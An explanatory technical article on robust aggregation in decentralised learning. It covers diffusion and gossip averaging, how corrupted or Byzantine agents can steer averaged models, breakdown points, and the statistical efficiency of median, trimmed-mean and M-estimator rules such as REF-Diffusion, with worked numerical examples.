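# Robust aggregation in decentralised learning: why averaging with neighbours needs robust combination rules

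## How agents learn by averaging with their neighbours

Decentralised learning trains one model on data held in many places, without moving the data or using a central computer to run the training. Each participant, or agent, trains its own copy of the model on its own data, sends the result to the agents it is linked to, and combines the models it receives with its own, usually by taking a weighted average. Robust aggregation is the study of other combination rules, under which training still works when some agents send wrong models because of a fault, bad data or malice.

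Much of the early work came from signal processing, where the agents were often sensors. *Networked Signal and Information Processing* (Vlaski, Kar and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, describes two typical uses. In one, agents at sites across the United States learn to predict rain, and each benefits from its neighbours because nearby places have similar weather. In the other, eight control areas of a test power grid estimate the state of the whole grid, although each area has only its own measurements. Researchers now use the same steps to train neural networks.

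### The shared problem and the two steps of diffusion

Suppose there are K agents. A model is a list of numbers w, and a loss function gives the size of the model's error on a piece of data. The expected loss of agent k, written Jₖ(w), is the loss that w would incur on average over the data agent k draws. The agents look for the single w that minimises the average of these expected losses:

J(w) = (1/K) · [J₁(w) + J₂(w) + … + J_K(w)]

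Vlaski, Schroth and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, state the problem in this form, which covers both simple regression and deep networks. No agent can solve it alone, because J depends on every agent's data. An agent cannot even compute its own Jₖ exactly, because it has only samples. From them it gets a noisy estimate of the gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest.

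Diffusion is the standard algorithm for the problem, and each round of it has two steps. Agent k first moves its model a short way against its estimated gradient:

φₖ = wₖ − μ · (estimated gradient of Jₖ at wₖ)

Here μ is the step size. The agent then sends φₖ to its neighbours, receives theirs, and takes a weighted average over its neighbourhood:

new wₖ = sum of aₖₗ · φₗ over all agents l in the neighbourhood of k

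The weights aₖₗ are nonnegative and add up to one for each agent k. The neighbourhood includes agent k itself, so an agent with two links averages three models. Sayed (2012), in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, interprets each weight as how much one agent trusts another.

Agents commonly use either uniform or Metropolis weights. With uniform weights, agent k gives every model in its neighbourhood the weight 1/nₖ, where nₖ is the size of that neighbourhood, including agent k itself. With Metropolis weights, it gives neighbour l's model the weight 1/max(nₖ, nₗ) and its own model the remainder, so that the weights sum to one. According to *Distributed Detection over Adaptive Networks* (2016), Metropolis weights make all agents count equally in the long run, while uniform weights make each agent count in proportion to the size of its neighbourhood. For example, in a chain of four agents,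 the two at the ends have neighbourhoods of two and the two in the middle have neighbourhoods of three. Each end agent has 20% of the influence on the final model under uniform weights and each middle agent has 30%, whereas each agent has 25% under Metropolis weights.

Without the gradient step, diffusion becomes gossip averaging, which *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Convex Optimization over Networks* (Kluger, Attia and Koren, 2026) defines as repeated weighted averaging between neighbours. Before it was used in machine learning, DeGroot proposed it as a way for a group to reach agreement by pooling information. Nedic and Ozdaglar later combined it with local gradients, and Lian and colleagues introduced a version for machine learning, decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent. *Theoretical Analysis of Primal-Dual Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Decentralized Optimization*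 (2022) gives that algorithm's update rule as a gradient step at every agent followed by a weighted average over the neighbourhood, which is the same as diffusion. An older variant averages the neighbours' previous models and adds only the agent's own gradient step. Diffusion also includes the neighbours' newest gradient steps, and it remains stable over a wider range of step sizes.

In a small example of one round, four agents, A, B, C and D, form a ring, so A has links to B and D but not to C. Each agent has one measurement and a model that is a single number, and its loss is half the squared difference between the two. The best shared model is the mean of the four measurements, which is 12. All four models start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, so the gradient step moves each model halfway to its agent's measurement. Every neighbourhood has three members, so both recipes give each model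 a weight of one third.

| Agent | Own measurement | After the gradient step | Models in the neighbourhood | After the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 3, 3, 6 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 3, 6, 12 | 7 |
| C | 24 | 12 | 6, 12, 3 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 12, 3, 3 | 6 |

The gradient step moved the mean of the four models from 0 to 6, half the distance to the right answer, 12. Averaging with neighbours left the mean at 6 and narrowed the models' range from 3 to 12 down to 4 to 7. The mean is 9 after a second round and 10.5 after a third, and it keeps approaching 12.

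The individual models do not all arrive there. With the step size fixed at 0.5, they settle at about 9.8, 13.0, 13.4 and 11.8, because each agent's own data pull its model away from the others in every round. With a step size of 0.05, all four settle within 0.3 of the right answer, but they take many more rounds.

### Why agents average

The weighted average of the models an agent has received is the point with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them. Suppose agent k looks for the w that minimises the sum of aₖₗ · ‖φₗ − w‖² over its neighbourhood. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so the weighted differences φₗ − w sum to zero. Since the weights add up to one, w must be the weighted average. Vlaski and colleagues use this fact to explain both the appeal of averaging and its weakness, which is that squared distance grows so fast that one far-off model can move the minimum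 anywhere.

Averaging also reduces noise. If K agents have independent estimates of the same quantity, each with variance σ², the sum of the estimates has variance Kσ², so their average has variance σ²/K. Averaging four such estimates cuts the variance to a quarter and the typical error to half. The tutorial by Vlaski and colleagues shows the same gain in learning. When the agents have equally noisy gradients and symmetric weights, the excess loss that remains after long training is proportional to μσ²/K. Doubling the number of agents halves this loss, just as it would if one computer pooled all the raw data. Other combination rules, such as the median, keep only part of this gain.

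The argument assumes that the estimates are equally good. When some agents have much noisier data than others, equal weights waste information, and an agent does better by giving more weight to neighbours with less noise. *Diffusion Strategies Outperform Consensus Strategies for Distributed Estimation over Adaptive Networks* (2012) compares uniform and Metropolis weights with weights based on each agent's noise variance. Diffusion did especially well with the variance-based weights, since the other two don't account for differences in data quality.

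### How fast information spreads

One round of averaging carries information only to immediate neighbours. In the ring, C's measurement of 24 reaches A only in the second round, through B and D. With repeated averaging and symmetric weights, every agent in a connected network approaches the average of all the starting models. The spectral gap γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the speed. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, define γ so that one round of averaging multiplies the distance between the agents' models and their common mean by at most 1 − γ. After t rounds the factor is at most (1 − γ)ᵗ, so disagreement falls exponentially. If every agent is linked to every other and all weights are equal, the gap is 1 and one round brings every agent to the mean. The gap is 0 when the network is split into groups that never exchange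 anything with each other.

The ring of four has a gap of 2/3. In the table, the distance from the mean fell to exactly one third of what it had been, and five rounds of averaging alone would bring it below 1% of its starting value. If the link between D and A fails, the ring becomes a chain, the gap under Metropolis weights drops to about 0.2, and the same reduction takes 22 rounds. On a ring of n agents, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n². *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) relates this rate to the graph's diameter, the greatest number of links separating any two agents. A ring of 100 agents with weights of one third needs about 3,500 rounds for the same reduction.

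The algebraic connectivity, λ₂, is a related quantity that depends on the graph but not on the averaging weights. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has each agent's number of links on its diagonal and −1 wherever two agents share a link. λ₂ is small when removing a few links would split the graph in two. For four agents, it is 4 with all possible links, 2 for the ring, about 0.59 for the chain and 0 for a graph in separate pieces. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, define the spectral gap as λ₂ divided by the Laplacian's largest eigenvalue. This gives 0.5 for the ring, while the definition of He and colleagues gives 0.67, so values from different papers are not directly comparable, although both measures are higher for better-connected networks.

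Slow mixing reduces accuracy as well as speed. The tutorial by Vlaski and colleagues gives a formula for the long-run squared error of diffusion that contains the term μσ²/K and two terms proportional to μ². One of these two grows as 1/γ. The other grows as 1/γ² and also with heterogeneity, the extent to which the agents' gradients differ because their data differ (measured here as the mean squared size of the agents' gradients at the shared optimum). Small step sizes make both terms negligible, but they can dominate on a sparse network where the agents have very different data.

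The gap γ also limits how many agents are worth having. Kluger and colleagues fix a total budget of N gradient computations and find the largest number of agents that can share the work and still match the accuracy of one central computer with the same budget. For convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, the best earlier guarantee was about γ·√N agents. Their method raises it to about √γ · N^(3/4), and they prove that no method in the standard class can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the guarantee rises from 100 agents to 100,000 for a gap of 0.01 and a budget of 100 million gradients.

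Neither the fastest-mixing weights nor those that give every agent equal influence are always the best choice. *Distributed Detection over Adaptive Networks* compares uniform weights with Metropolis weights, which give equal influence, on ten sensors that must decide which of two hypotheses explains their noisy readings. Uniform weights mixed faster, with a second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix (one minus the gap) of 0.7, against 0.83 for Metropolis weights. They also gave fewer errors on average across the network. But the best-connected sensor did better with Metropolis weights, and in theory all the sensors would at very small step sizes, because sensors with equally good data should count equally.

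### Corrupted agents

All of this assumes that every agent sends the model it should. Gaucher and colleagues list faulty software, corrupted local data and hacked machines as ordinary ways this can fail. Any agent that sends wrong messages counts as corrupted, but the damage it can do depends on the cause. A plain fault, such as a sensor stuck at one value, isn't designed to cause harm or avoid detection.

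A poisoned agent follows the algorithm correctly but trains on bad data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of a social media platform whose users train a content filter together, and where some users deliberately label harmful posts as safe. Those users' devices compute gradients correctly, but from false labels. The messages they send are wrong but still come from a real training step, which can limit how far they stray.

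A Byzantine agent has no such limit. The name comes from work by Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computer networks, and it stands for the worst case. In the version He and colleagues use, Byzantine agents may send anything, know the data and models of every honest agent, and work together. They cannot directly change an honest agent's model or tamper with messages between two honest agents. Real attackers rarely know this much, but the assumption is useful because a rule that withstands a Byzantine agent also withstands a faulty or poisoned one, though it may make sacrifices for protection that the milder cases do not require.

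### What changes without a server

Most research on corrupted agents began with federated learning, in which a central server coordinates the training. In federated averaging, the standard method, the server sends its current model to a selection of agents, each agent takes several gradient steps on its own data and returns the result, and the server averages the results. The network is a star with the server at its centre. If the server fails, training stops, which is one reason to decentralise. A fully decentralised system may still need a trusted authority to set up the task, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists what kind it needs as an open question.

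A server has advantages for defence because it can compare all the models from a round and sends everyone the same result. In a peer-to-peer network, no agent can compare them all. Agent A in the ring never receives C's model, and must judge B's and D's models against only its own.

A corrupted agent can also send different models to different neighbours. With a central server, it sends one model per round to a single recipient. In the ring, a corrupted B could send 100 to A and −100 to C, driving their models apart. Secure broadcast protocols would prevent this by guaranteeing that all honest agents receive the same message, but He and colleagues explain that these protocols are poorly suited to sparse networks. In the versions that use digital signatures, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of agents, and every agent must know the identity of every other.

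For the same reason, the number of corrupted agents is a poor measure of the danger. The danger depends, He and colleagues argue, on the total weight that honest agents give to their corrupted neighbours. Imagine one hub with links to 99 other agents that have no links among themselves. The hub is 1% of the network, but under uniform weights it supplies half of every other agent's average. Metropolis weights cut the hub's share to one hundredth if it reports its number of links truthfully, but if it claims to have only one link, its share returns to half. Peng and colleagues count agents instead of weights, but draw a similar distinction between the global contamination rate, which is the corrupted share of the whole network, and the local contamination rate, which is the largest corrupted share in any honest agent's neighbourhood. One corrupted agent in the ring of four makes the global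 rate 25% and the local rate 33%.

The position of the corrupted agents also matters, because honest agents can rely only on links with each other. In work on robust methods, the spectral gap and algebraic connectivity therefore refer to the graph that remains after all corrupted agents are removed. If A and B in the ring are corrupted, C and D are still linked and can learn from each other. If A and C are corrupted instead, B and D have no honest path between them, so no combination rule can reliably train a model on the data of both.

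## One corrupted agent in a network that averages

One corrupted agent can ruin the model that 31 honest agents are training with it. In *Robust and Efficient Aggregation for Distributed Learning*, Vlaski and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated network of 32 agents, all linked to one another, that learn the ten coefficients of a linear formula. One agent adds the same constant, δ, to every number it sends. Averaging shrinks this constant but doesn't remove it, so each round shifts the honest agents' estimates. These shifts accumulate over many rounds, and with a small step size the error can grow far larger than δ.

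### A single round

Suppose an agent's neighbourhood contains five models, each a single number. Four come from honest agents, including the agent itself, and are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Whoever controls the fifth agent wants the average to be 5, so the five models must add up to 25. The honest ones add up to 4, so the fifth agent sends 21.

The median, the middle of the five values when sorted, remains 1.0. If the agent drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, it gets about 1.03.

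Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove the general version for a server that combines gradients from many machines. Suppose the rule is a weighted sum with fixed weights a₁ to aₙ, and the last agent wants the result to be U. It sends

φₙ = (U − a₁φ₁ − … − aₙ₋₁φₙ₋₁) / aₙ

and the result is exactly U. The formula works for each coordinate separately, so the agent can choose the entire model. Lowering its weight from 1/5 to 1/100 only makes the necessary message larger: to move the average by 4, it must send a value 400 above an honest one instead of 20 above. A weight of zero would stop it, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which agent is corrupted.

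The formula uses the honest models, which a real attacker may not know, but a good guess is nearly as effective. If the attacker guesses each of the four honest values to within 0.1, the average is still within 0.08 of 5.

Some rules that are not weighted sums also fail. Blanchard and colleagues consider a rule that picks the model with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. It resists one corrupted agent but not two. If a sixth agent, also corrupted, joins the example and sends 5, the mean of the six models is exactly 5. The rule then picks 5, because the mean minimises the sum of squared distances. The first corrupted agent's message of 21 moves the mean away from the honest models, and the second sends a model equal to that mean.

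### The breakdown point

Statisticians compare rules by their breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that someone must corrupt to move the output without limit. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 work.

If one input to a weighted average has positive weight a, adding t to it while the others stay fixed moves the output by a·t. However small a is, a large enough t moves the output any distance. The smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move the output arbitrarily far, which is one definition of the breakdown point, is therefore 1/n for n inputs, and it falls towards zero as n grows. Another definition is the largest share of corrupted inputs that a rule can withstand. The MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) show that, under this definition, the breakdown point is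 exactly zero for an average of any number of inputs. The two definitions differ by one input, and under both, adding honest agents never makes an average safe.

With five inputs, it takes three corrupted ones to move the median without limit, but only two to do the same to the average that drops the highest and lowest values. No rule can do better than the median in this respect if its output rises by 10 when every input rises by 10, as one would want for combining models. Suppose half the inputs lie near 1 and half near 1,001. Either half could be the honest one, so a rule that withstood corruption of half its inputs would have to stay close to both values, however far apart they were, which is impossible.

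### The error in the 32-agent network

In each round of the experiment, every agent draws ten random inputs with mean zero and variance one. It then observes an output, which is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its true coefficient, plus noise with variance 0.01. The agent takes a gradient step to reduce its squared prediction error and sends the result to everyone. The corrupted agent does the same but first adds δ to each of its ten coordinates. Vlaski and colleagues varied δ from 10 to 10,000. Averaging failed, with the squared error plotted on a scale that reaches one billion. The median and an estimator based on Tukey's loss function kept the model close to the true coefficients.

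A short calculation gives the size of the error under averaging. Since all 32 agents average the same 32 messages with equal weights, they all hold the same model after each round. Let e(i) be the expected error of one coefficient after round i. The inputs have unit variance, so the expected gradient equals the current error, and a gradient step with step size μ removes a fraction μ of it. The corrupted agent then contributes δ with weight 1/32:

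e(i) = (1 − μ) · e(i−1) + δ/32

The error stops growing when each round removes as much as it adds, that is, when μ·e = δ/32. It therefore settles at

e = δ/(32μ)

Vlaski and colleagues do not state their step size, so the value used here, μ = 0.01, is illustrative. With δ = 1,000, the corrupted agent adds 31.25 to each coefficient per round, and the error in each coefficient settles at 3,125. If the agents start at the right answer, the error is about 300 after ten rounds and about 1,980 after 100.

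The final error depends on the step size μ because only the gradient steps pull the model back. When μ is small, each step corrects little of the existing error, so pushes from many past rounds accumulate.

| Step size μ | Push per round | Error at which it settles | Rounds to reach half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.25 | 312.5 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 31.25 | 3,125 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 31.25 | 31,250 | 693 |

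In an honest network, a smaller step size improves the final model because it averages out more noise. Here it has the opposite effect. Shrinking the step size over time, which many convergence proofs require, makes things worse still. If μ is 1/i in round i, the error never settles and grows by about 16 per round. (A poisoned agent's false gradient passes through the step size like any other, so its push shrinks along with μ and stays within bounds if the gradient does.)

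A δ far smaller than 1,000 is enough to do harm. If all 32 agents are honest and μ is 0.01, each coefficient has a long-run variance of about μ · 0.01/(2 · 32), which gives a typical error of about 0.00125. A δ of only 0.0004 produces a permanent error of the same size. Noise in the data makes honest messages vary by about 0.001 per coordinate from round to round, so this push would be hard to notice in any one message. It does harm because it always points in the same direction, while the noise cancels out.

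In a further set of runs, Vlaski and colleagues fixed δ at 1,000 and raised the share of corrupted agents from zero to a half. Under the recursion, the error grows in proportion to the number of corrupted agents, so one would produce an error of 3,125 and 16 would produce an error of 50,000. Both models are useless, so the first corrupted agent causes most of the practical harm. The failure does not depend on every agent being linked to every other. On a sparser network with symmetric weights, the mean of the 32 models follows the same recursion, although agents near the corrupted one have larger errors than those far away.

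### An agent that never updates

An agent can also determine the result for a whole network by never changing its value. In gossip averaging without gradient steps, if one agent in a connected network sends the same value c in every round and ignores what it receives, all the honest agents' values converge to c.

To see why, write the honest agents' models as a list x. Let the matrix W hold the weights that honest agents give one another, and let b list the weights they give the corrupted agent. One round of averaging is

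new x = W·x + b·c

Each honest agent's weights add up to one, so whatever an agent does not give to honest agents it gives to the corrupted one. If all the honest models were equal to c, averaging would therefore leave them there. Now let z be the list of gaps between the honest models and c. Subtracting c from both sides leaves

new z = W·z

and after t rounds the gaps are Wᵗ times what they were at the start. In W, the row of an agent with no link to the corrupted agent adds up to one, but the row of an agent that has such a link adds up to less. These neighbours lose part of their gap in every round. Their own neighbours then average over smaller gaps, and the loss spreads along the links. With n honest agents in a connected network, every row of Wⁿ adds up to less than one, so the largest gap shrinks by at least some fixed factor every n rounds. It must go to zero.

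In a line of three agents, for example, A and B are honest and have agreed on 12, while C, which is linked only to B, always sends 6. With uniform weights, A averages two models, its own and B's, and B averages all three.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 9.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 10.17 | 8.78 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.16 | 6.78 | 6 |
| 20 | 6.19 | 6.13 | 6 |

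After the first round, both gaps shrink by exactly one sixth per round. If C had averaged like the others, all three would have settled at about 10.3. C never sends an extreme value, and 6 could easily be an honest measurement. Adding honest agents only delays the outcome. On a line of ten honest agents with Metropolis weights and a corrupted agent at one end, the gap eventually halves about every 93 rounds. With 100 honest agents, it eventually halves about every 8,500 rounds.

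Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, prove that the same thing happens when honest agents also take gradient steps, provided the step sizes shrink to zero. The corrupted agent can choose any value, so it can, for example, force every honest agent's variables to zero. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) describes this outcome, among others, for decentralised gradient descent.

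With a fixed step size, the honest agents' data keep them from moving all the way to the corrupted model. In the 32-agent regression network, if one agent always sends a model at distance c from the truth, the others settle at a distance of c/(1 + 31μ) from the truth. They move 24% of the way to the corrupted model when the step size μ is 0.1, 76% when it is 0.01 and 97% when it is 0.001. A small step size helps this attacker too, although here the error can't exceed c.

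Changing the weights during training does not by itself protect a network from corrupted agents. In some diffusion networks, agents adapt their weights to the data they receive so that they can learn from neighbours with related tasks and disregard the others. *Resilient Distributed Diffusion in Networks with Adversaries* (2020) describes attacks that exploit this adaptation to drive honest agents to a state the attacker chooses.

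Honest agents could look out for a neighbour that never changes its model, but a more careful attacker can avoid detection entirely. Sundaram and Gharesifard show this for any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when every agent is honest. The corrupted agent follows the algorithm but uses a different loss function, chosen to move the optimum where it wants. For instance, the four agents in the ring, with measurements of 6, 12, 24 and 6, should agree on 12. If the last agent wants them to agree on 20, it behaves throughout as if it had measured 38. An honest agent could have measured 38, so the others cannot tell from its messages that it is corrupted, and an exact algorithm must return 20.

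The argument applies to every exact algorithm, including those that do not average, so a method that limits what one agent can do must sometimes miss the optimum when all agents are honest. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes this loss of optimality as the price of resilience. The size of the loss depends on the rule and on how much the honest agents' data differ.

### Agents that learn from rewards

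Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the same weakness in cooperative reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error to earn numerical rewards. They studied an algorithm for agents that aim to maximise their team's average reward but see only their own rewards. Each agent estimates the team's average reward and the total reward to expect from each situation. It updates both estimates from its own experience, averages each with its neighbours' corresponding estimates, and uses the results to improve its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions.

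The deviating agent skips the averaging, learns from its own rewards alone, and sends out its estimates as usual. In the weight matrix, it gives itself a weight of one and everyone else zero, like the agent that never updates. The difference is that its estimates change until they fit its own rewards. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta proved, for linear estimates, that all the other agents' estimates converge to the same point as the deviating agent's, so the whole team learns to serve that agent's goal.

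The paper also includes a simulation with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five agents moved on a six-by-six grid, and each lost reward for its distance from its own target and for collisions. All five were linked to one another, and the honest ones used weights of 1/5. After 200 episodes of training without a deviating agent, every agent reached its target. With one deviating agent, only that agent reached its target. Its reward did not depend on whether the others reached theirs, so the estimates it spread gave them no reason to go there.

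Later the same year, *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presented a version that resists such attacks. The paper gives an example showing that it is not enough to discard the H highest and H lowest values of each parameter before averaging, where H is the number of corrupted agents to withstand. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one state and 4 less in another, and they estimate the team's average reward using a formula with two parameters, a starting level and a slope. A corrupted agent always sends a level of 5 and a slope of −10. Even with this trimming, the honest agents' estimate for the first state rose above 3, more than any of them ever received there, because trimming limited each parameter separately but not the estimate they produced together.

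One method trims estimates of the neighbours' prediction errors instead of their parameters. All agents describe a situation by the same list of features, so an honest update based on that situation can change the parameters only along one known direction. An agent can estimate how wrong a neighbour's last prediction was from the length of the neighbour's step in that direction. It trims and averages these estimates, then uses the result to update its own parameters. A corrupted agent may still send a long list of false parameters, but only one number derived from them affects the outcome. For neural networks, the agents do this in the output layer and use ordinary trimming in the hidden layers.

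Figura, Lin and colleagues tested the method on a similar grid with five agents, training for 10,000 episodes and averaging results over five runs. They compared H = 0, which means no trimming, with H = 1, against three kinds of corrupted agent. A greedy agent ignored the others' estimates, a faulty one always sent the same parameters, and a strategic one trained its messages to lower the team's reward. In all three cases, the honest agents did badly without trimming but learned near-optimal policies with H = 1. When no agent was corrupted, the two settings performed almost identically in this small task. However, trimming weakens the guarantee for linear estimates. Without trimming, and with only honest agents, the estimates converge to one exact solution. With trimming, the proof guarantees only that they end up near it, even if no agent is corrupted, and that the policies end up near a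 local optimum. The network also needs enough links for information to keep spreading after each agent has discarded up to 2H of its neighbours' messages.

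## The statistical cost of the median, and an estimator that lowers it

In the 32-agent network, the median kept the model close to the truth while averaging failed. But when every agent is honest, the median of their models is a noisier estimate of the centre than the mean. Vlaski and colleagues designed REF-Diffusion (robust and efficient diffusion) to recover most of the lost precision. It gives very distant models no weight and averages the others almost as usual.

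### How much precision the median loses

The statistical efficiency of a rule is the variance of the best estimator divided by the variance of that rule, when all inputs are honest. If the K inputs are normally distributed with variance σ², the best estimator is the mean, which has variance σ²/K.

The variance of the median follows from a short argument. About half of the K values fall below the true centre, but the exact number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √K/2. Near the centre, there are about K/(σ√(2π)) values per unit of distance. A surplus of √K/2 values on one side therefore shifts the median by

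(√K/2) ÷ (K/(σ√(2π))) = σ·√(π/(2K))

Squaring this gives a variance of πσ²/(2K), which is π/2 times the variance of the mean. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is therefore 2/π, or about 0.64. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) puts the loss at about 36% of the data.

This figure is a limit for large K. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million samples of each size up to 100 and found an efficiency of 0.664 for 32 values. The median of 32 models is thus about as precise as the mean of 21, or 20 if we use the limit. The median needs 50 models to match the mean of 32.

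The next table compares several rules for large numbers of models. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, but on sparse networks it also needs extra links. To withstand f corrupted agents, Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each received model by the sum of its squared distances to the K − f − 2 models closest to it and returns the model with the lowest score.

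| Combination rule | Efficiency on normal data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1/K |
| Trimmed mean, 5% from each end | 0.97 | 5% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 0.94 | 10% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 0.87 | 20% |
| Trimmed mean, 30% from each end | 0.80 | 30% |
| Trimmed mean, 40% from each end | 0.72 | 40% |
| Median | 0.64 | 50% |
| Krum, for models with many parameters | about 1/K | just under 50% |

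Krum does so badly because it keeps one agent's model and does no averaging. When a model has many parameters, no agent's version is close to the centre in all of them, so the one Krum keeps is roughly as noisy as a single agent's model. With 32 agents, Krum's efficiency is about 0.03.

Many agents have only a few neighbours, and the limits in the table are a poor guide for them. Park and colleagues' simulations give these figures for the median:

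| Models in the neighbourhood | Efficiency of the median | As precise as the mean of | Corrupted models it withstands | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.743 | 2.2 models | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.838 | 3.4 models | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.697 | 3.5 models | 2 | 3/5 |

Park and colleagues use the other definition of the breakdown point, which gives 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The median of four models does well because it averages the two middle values. A fifth model adds almost no precision but protects against a second corrupted agent.

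### Error rates for training with a median

Efficiency describes a single combination. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what happens over a whole training run in which a server combines gradients from K agents. Each agent has n data points from the same distribution, and a share α of the agents is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the distance between the trained model and the best one is of the order of

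- α/√n + 1/√(nK) + 1/n with the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately
- α/√n + 1/√(nK) with the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, if the trimmed share is at least α and in proportion to it.

These rates leave out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. The term 1/√(nK) is the error expected from pooling all the data, and α/√n is the error the Byzantine agents add. Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate than the sum of these terms.

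The extra 1/n in the median's rate comes from the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the gradient distribution. In a nearly normal distribution, the median and the mean differ by about one sixth of the skewness times the standard deviation. Averaging n data points divides both the skewness and the standard deviation by √n, so the gap shrinks as 1/n, and adding more agents does not reduce it. If 100 agents hold 100 data points each, 1/√(nK) and 1/n both equal 0.01. If the same 10,000 points are split among 1,000 agents, 1/√(nK) is still 0.01 but 1/n rises to 0.1.

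The trimmed mean avoids this term but needs stronger assumptions. It needs an upper limit on the share of Byzantine agents, and Yin and colleagues' proof requires gradients with thin tails, whereas the proof for the median requires only bounded skewness.

In their test on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, 40 agents trained a logistic regression model. Two of them had false labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y. Averaging reached 88.0% accuracy without the false labels and 76.8% with them. The median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. Each agent had 1,500 images drawn at random, so its gradient noise was small and close to normal, which suits the median.

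An error rate stated without constants does not show the median's 36% loss of efficiency. The median can have the best possible rate and still need about 50% more agents than the mean to reach the same accuracy.

### Skewed noise and no corrupted agents

If the noise is skewed enough, the median misses the optimum no matter how many honest agents take part. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives an example in which values x of 1 or more have density 3/x⁴. Most values lie close to 1, but a long tail of large ones raises the mean to 1.5, while the median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26.

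Suppose each agent draws one such value x per round, and its loss is half the squared difference between x and its model w. The expected loss is lowest at the mean, 1.5. Each agent's gradient is w − x, and the median of these gradients is zero when w equals the median of x, so training stops at 1.26. Adding agents only makes it stop there more reliably. The guarantee of Yin and colleagues does not cover this example, because the distribution's tail is so heavy that its skewness is infinite.

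In another of their examples, an odd number K of agents each draw +1 or −1 with equal probability. The mean of many draws is close to the true centre, 0, but the median is always +1 or −1. The median's variance is therefore 1 however many agents there are, the same as that of a single agent's draw, and its efficiency is 1/K.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that there are simple convex problems on which ordinary averaging converges to the optimum but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, regardless of the number of agents and even when none are corrupted. They also trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit class was half as common as the one before. The 16 agents had shuffled data and computed each gradient from a single image. The three median-type rules could not exceed 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because most gradients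 in any round came from those classes and the rules treated the rest as outliers. The trimmed mean did not have this limit, and neither did centred clipping, which shortens messages that lie far from the previous result before averaging.

They advise caution with these rules when batches are small, classes are unbalanced or the task involves language. For standard image recognition with large batches, the noise is close to normal and median-type rules may be good enough.

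### Changing the penalty

The weighted average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the models in a neighbourhood. Medians solve the same kind of problem with a different penalty on the difference between w and each model φₗ:

- The geometric median minimises the sum of aₖₗ · ‖φₗ − w‖, the distances themselves.
- The coordinate-wise median minimises the sum of aₖₗ · ‖φₗ − w‖₁, where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute differences in all coordinates.

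The two medians are the same for single numbers but can differ for models with more than one parameter. For the three models (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is also the mean. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a weighted average of the three models.

Estimators that minimise a sum of penalties are called M-estimators. REF-Diffusion works on one coordinate at a time, so from here on φₗ and w are single numbers. Let ρ be the penalty and ψ its derivative. At the minimum, the derivatives cancel:

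sum of aₖₗ · ψ(φₗ − w) = 0

Now define b(y) = ψ(y)/y, so that ψ(y) = b(y) · y. Substituting this and solving for w gives

w = [sum of aₖₗ · b(φₗ − w) · φₗ] / [sum of aₖₗ · b(φₗ − w)]

This is again a weighted average, but each original weight aₖₗ is multiplied by a factor b that depends on how far its model is from the result. Since w appears on both sides of the equation, the agent starts with a guess, computes the factors, takes the weighted average, and repeats until the result stops changing.

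For the squared penalty, b is constant and the formula returns the ordinary average. For the absolute penalty, b(y) is 1/|y|, so distant models count for less but never for nothing. The Huber penalty combines the two, with b equal to 1 up to a cutoff c and to c/|y| beyond it. Tukey's biweight, which Vlaski and colleagues use, goes further:

b(y) = (1 − (y/c)²)² if |y| < c, and 0 otherwise

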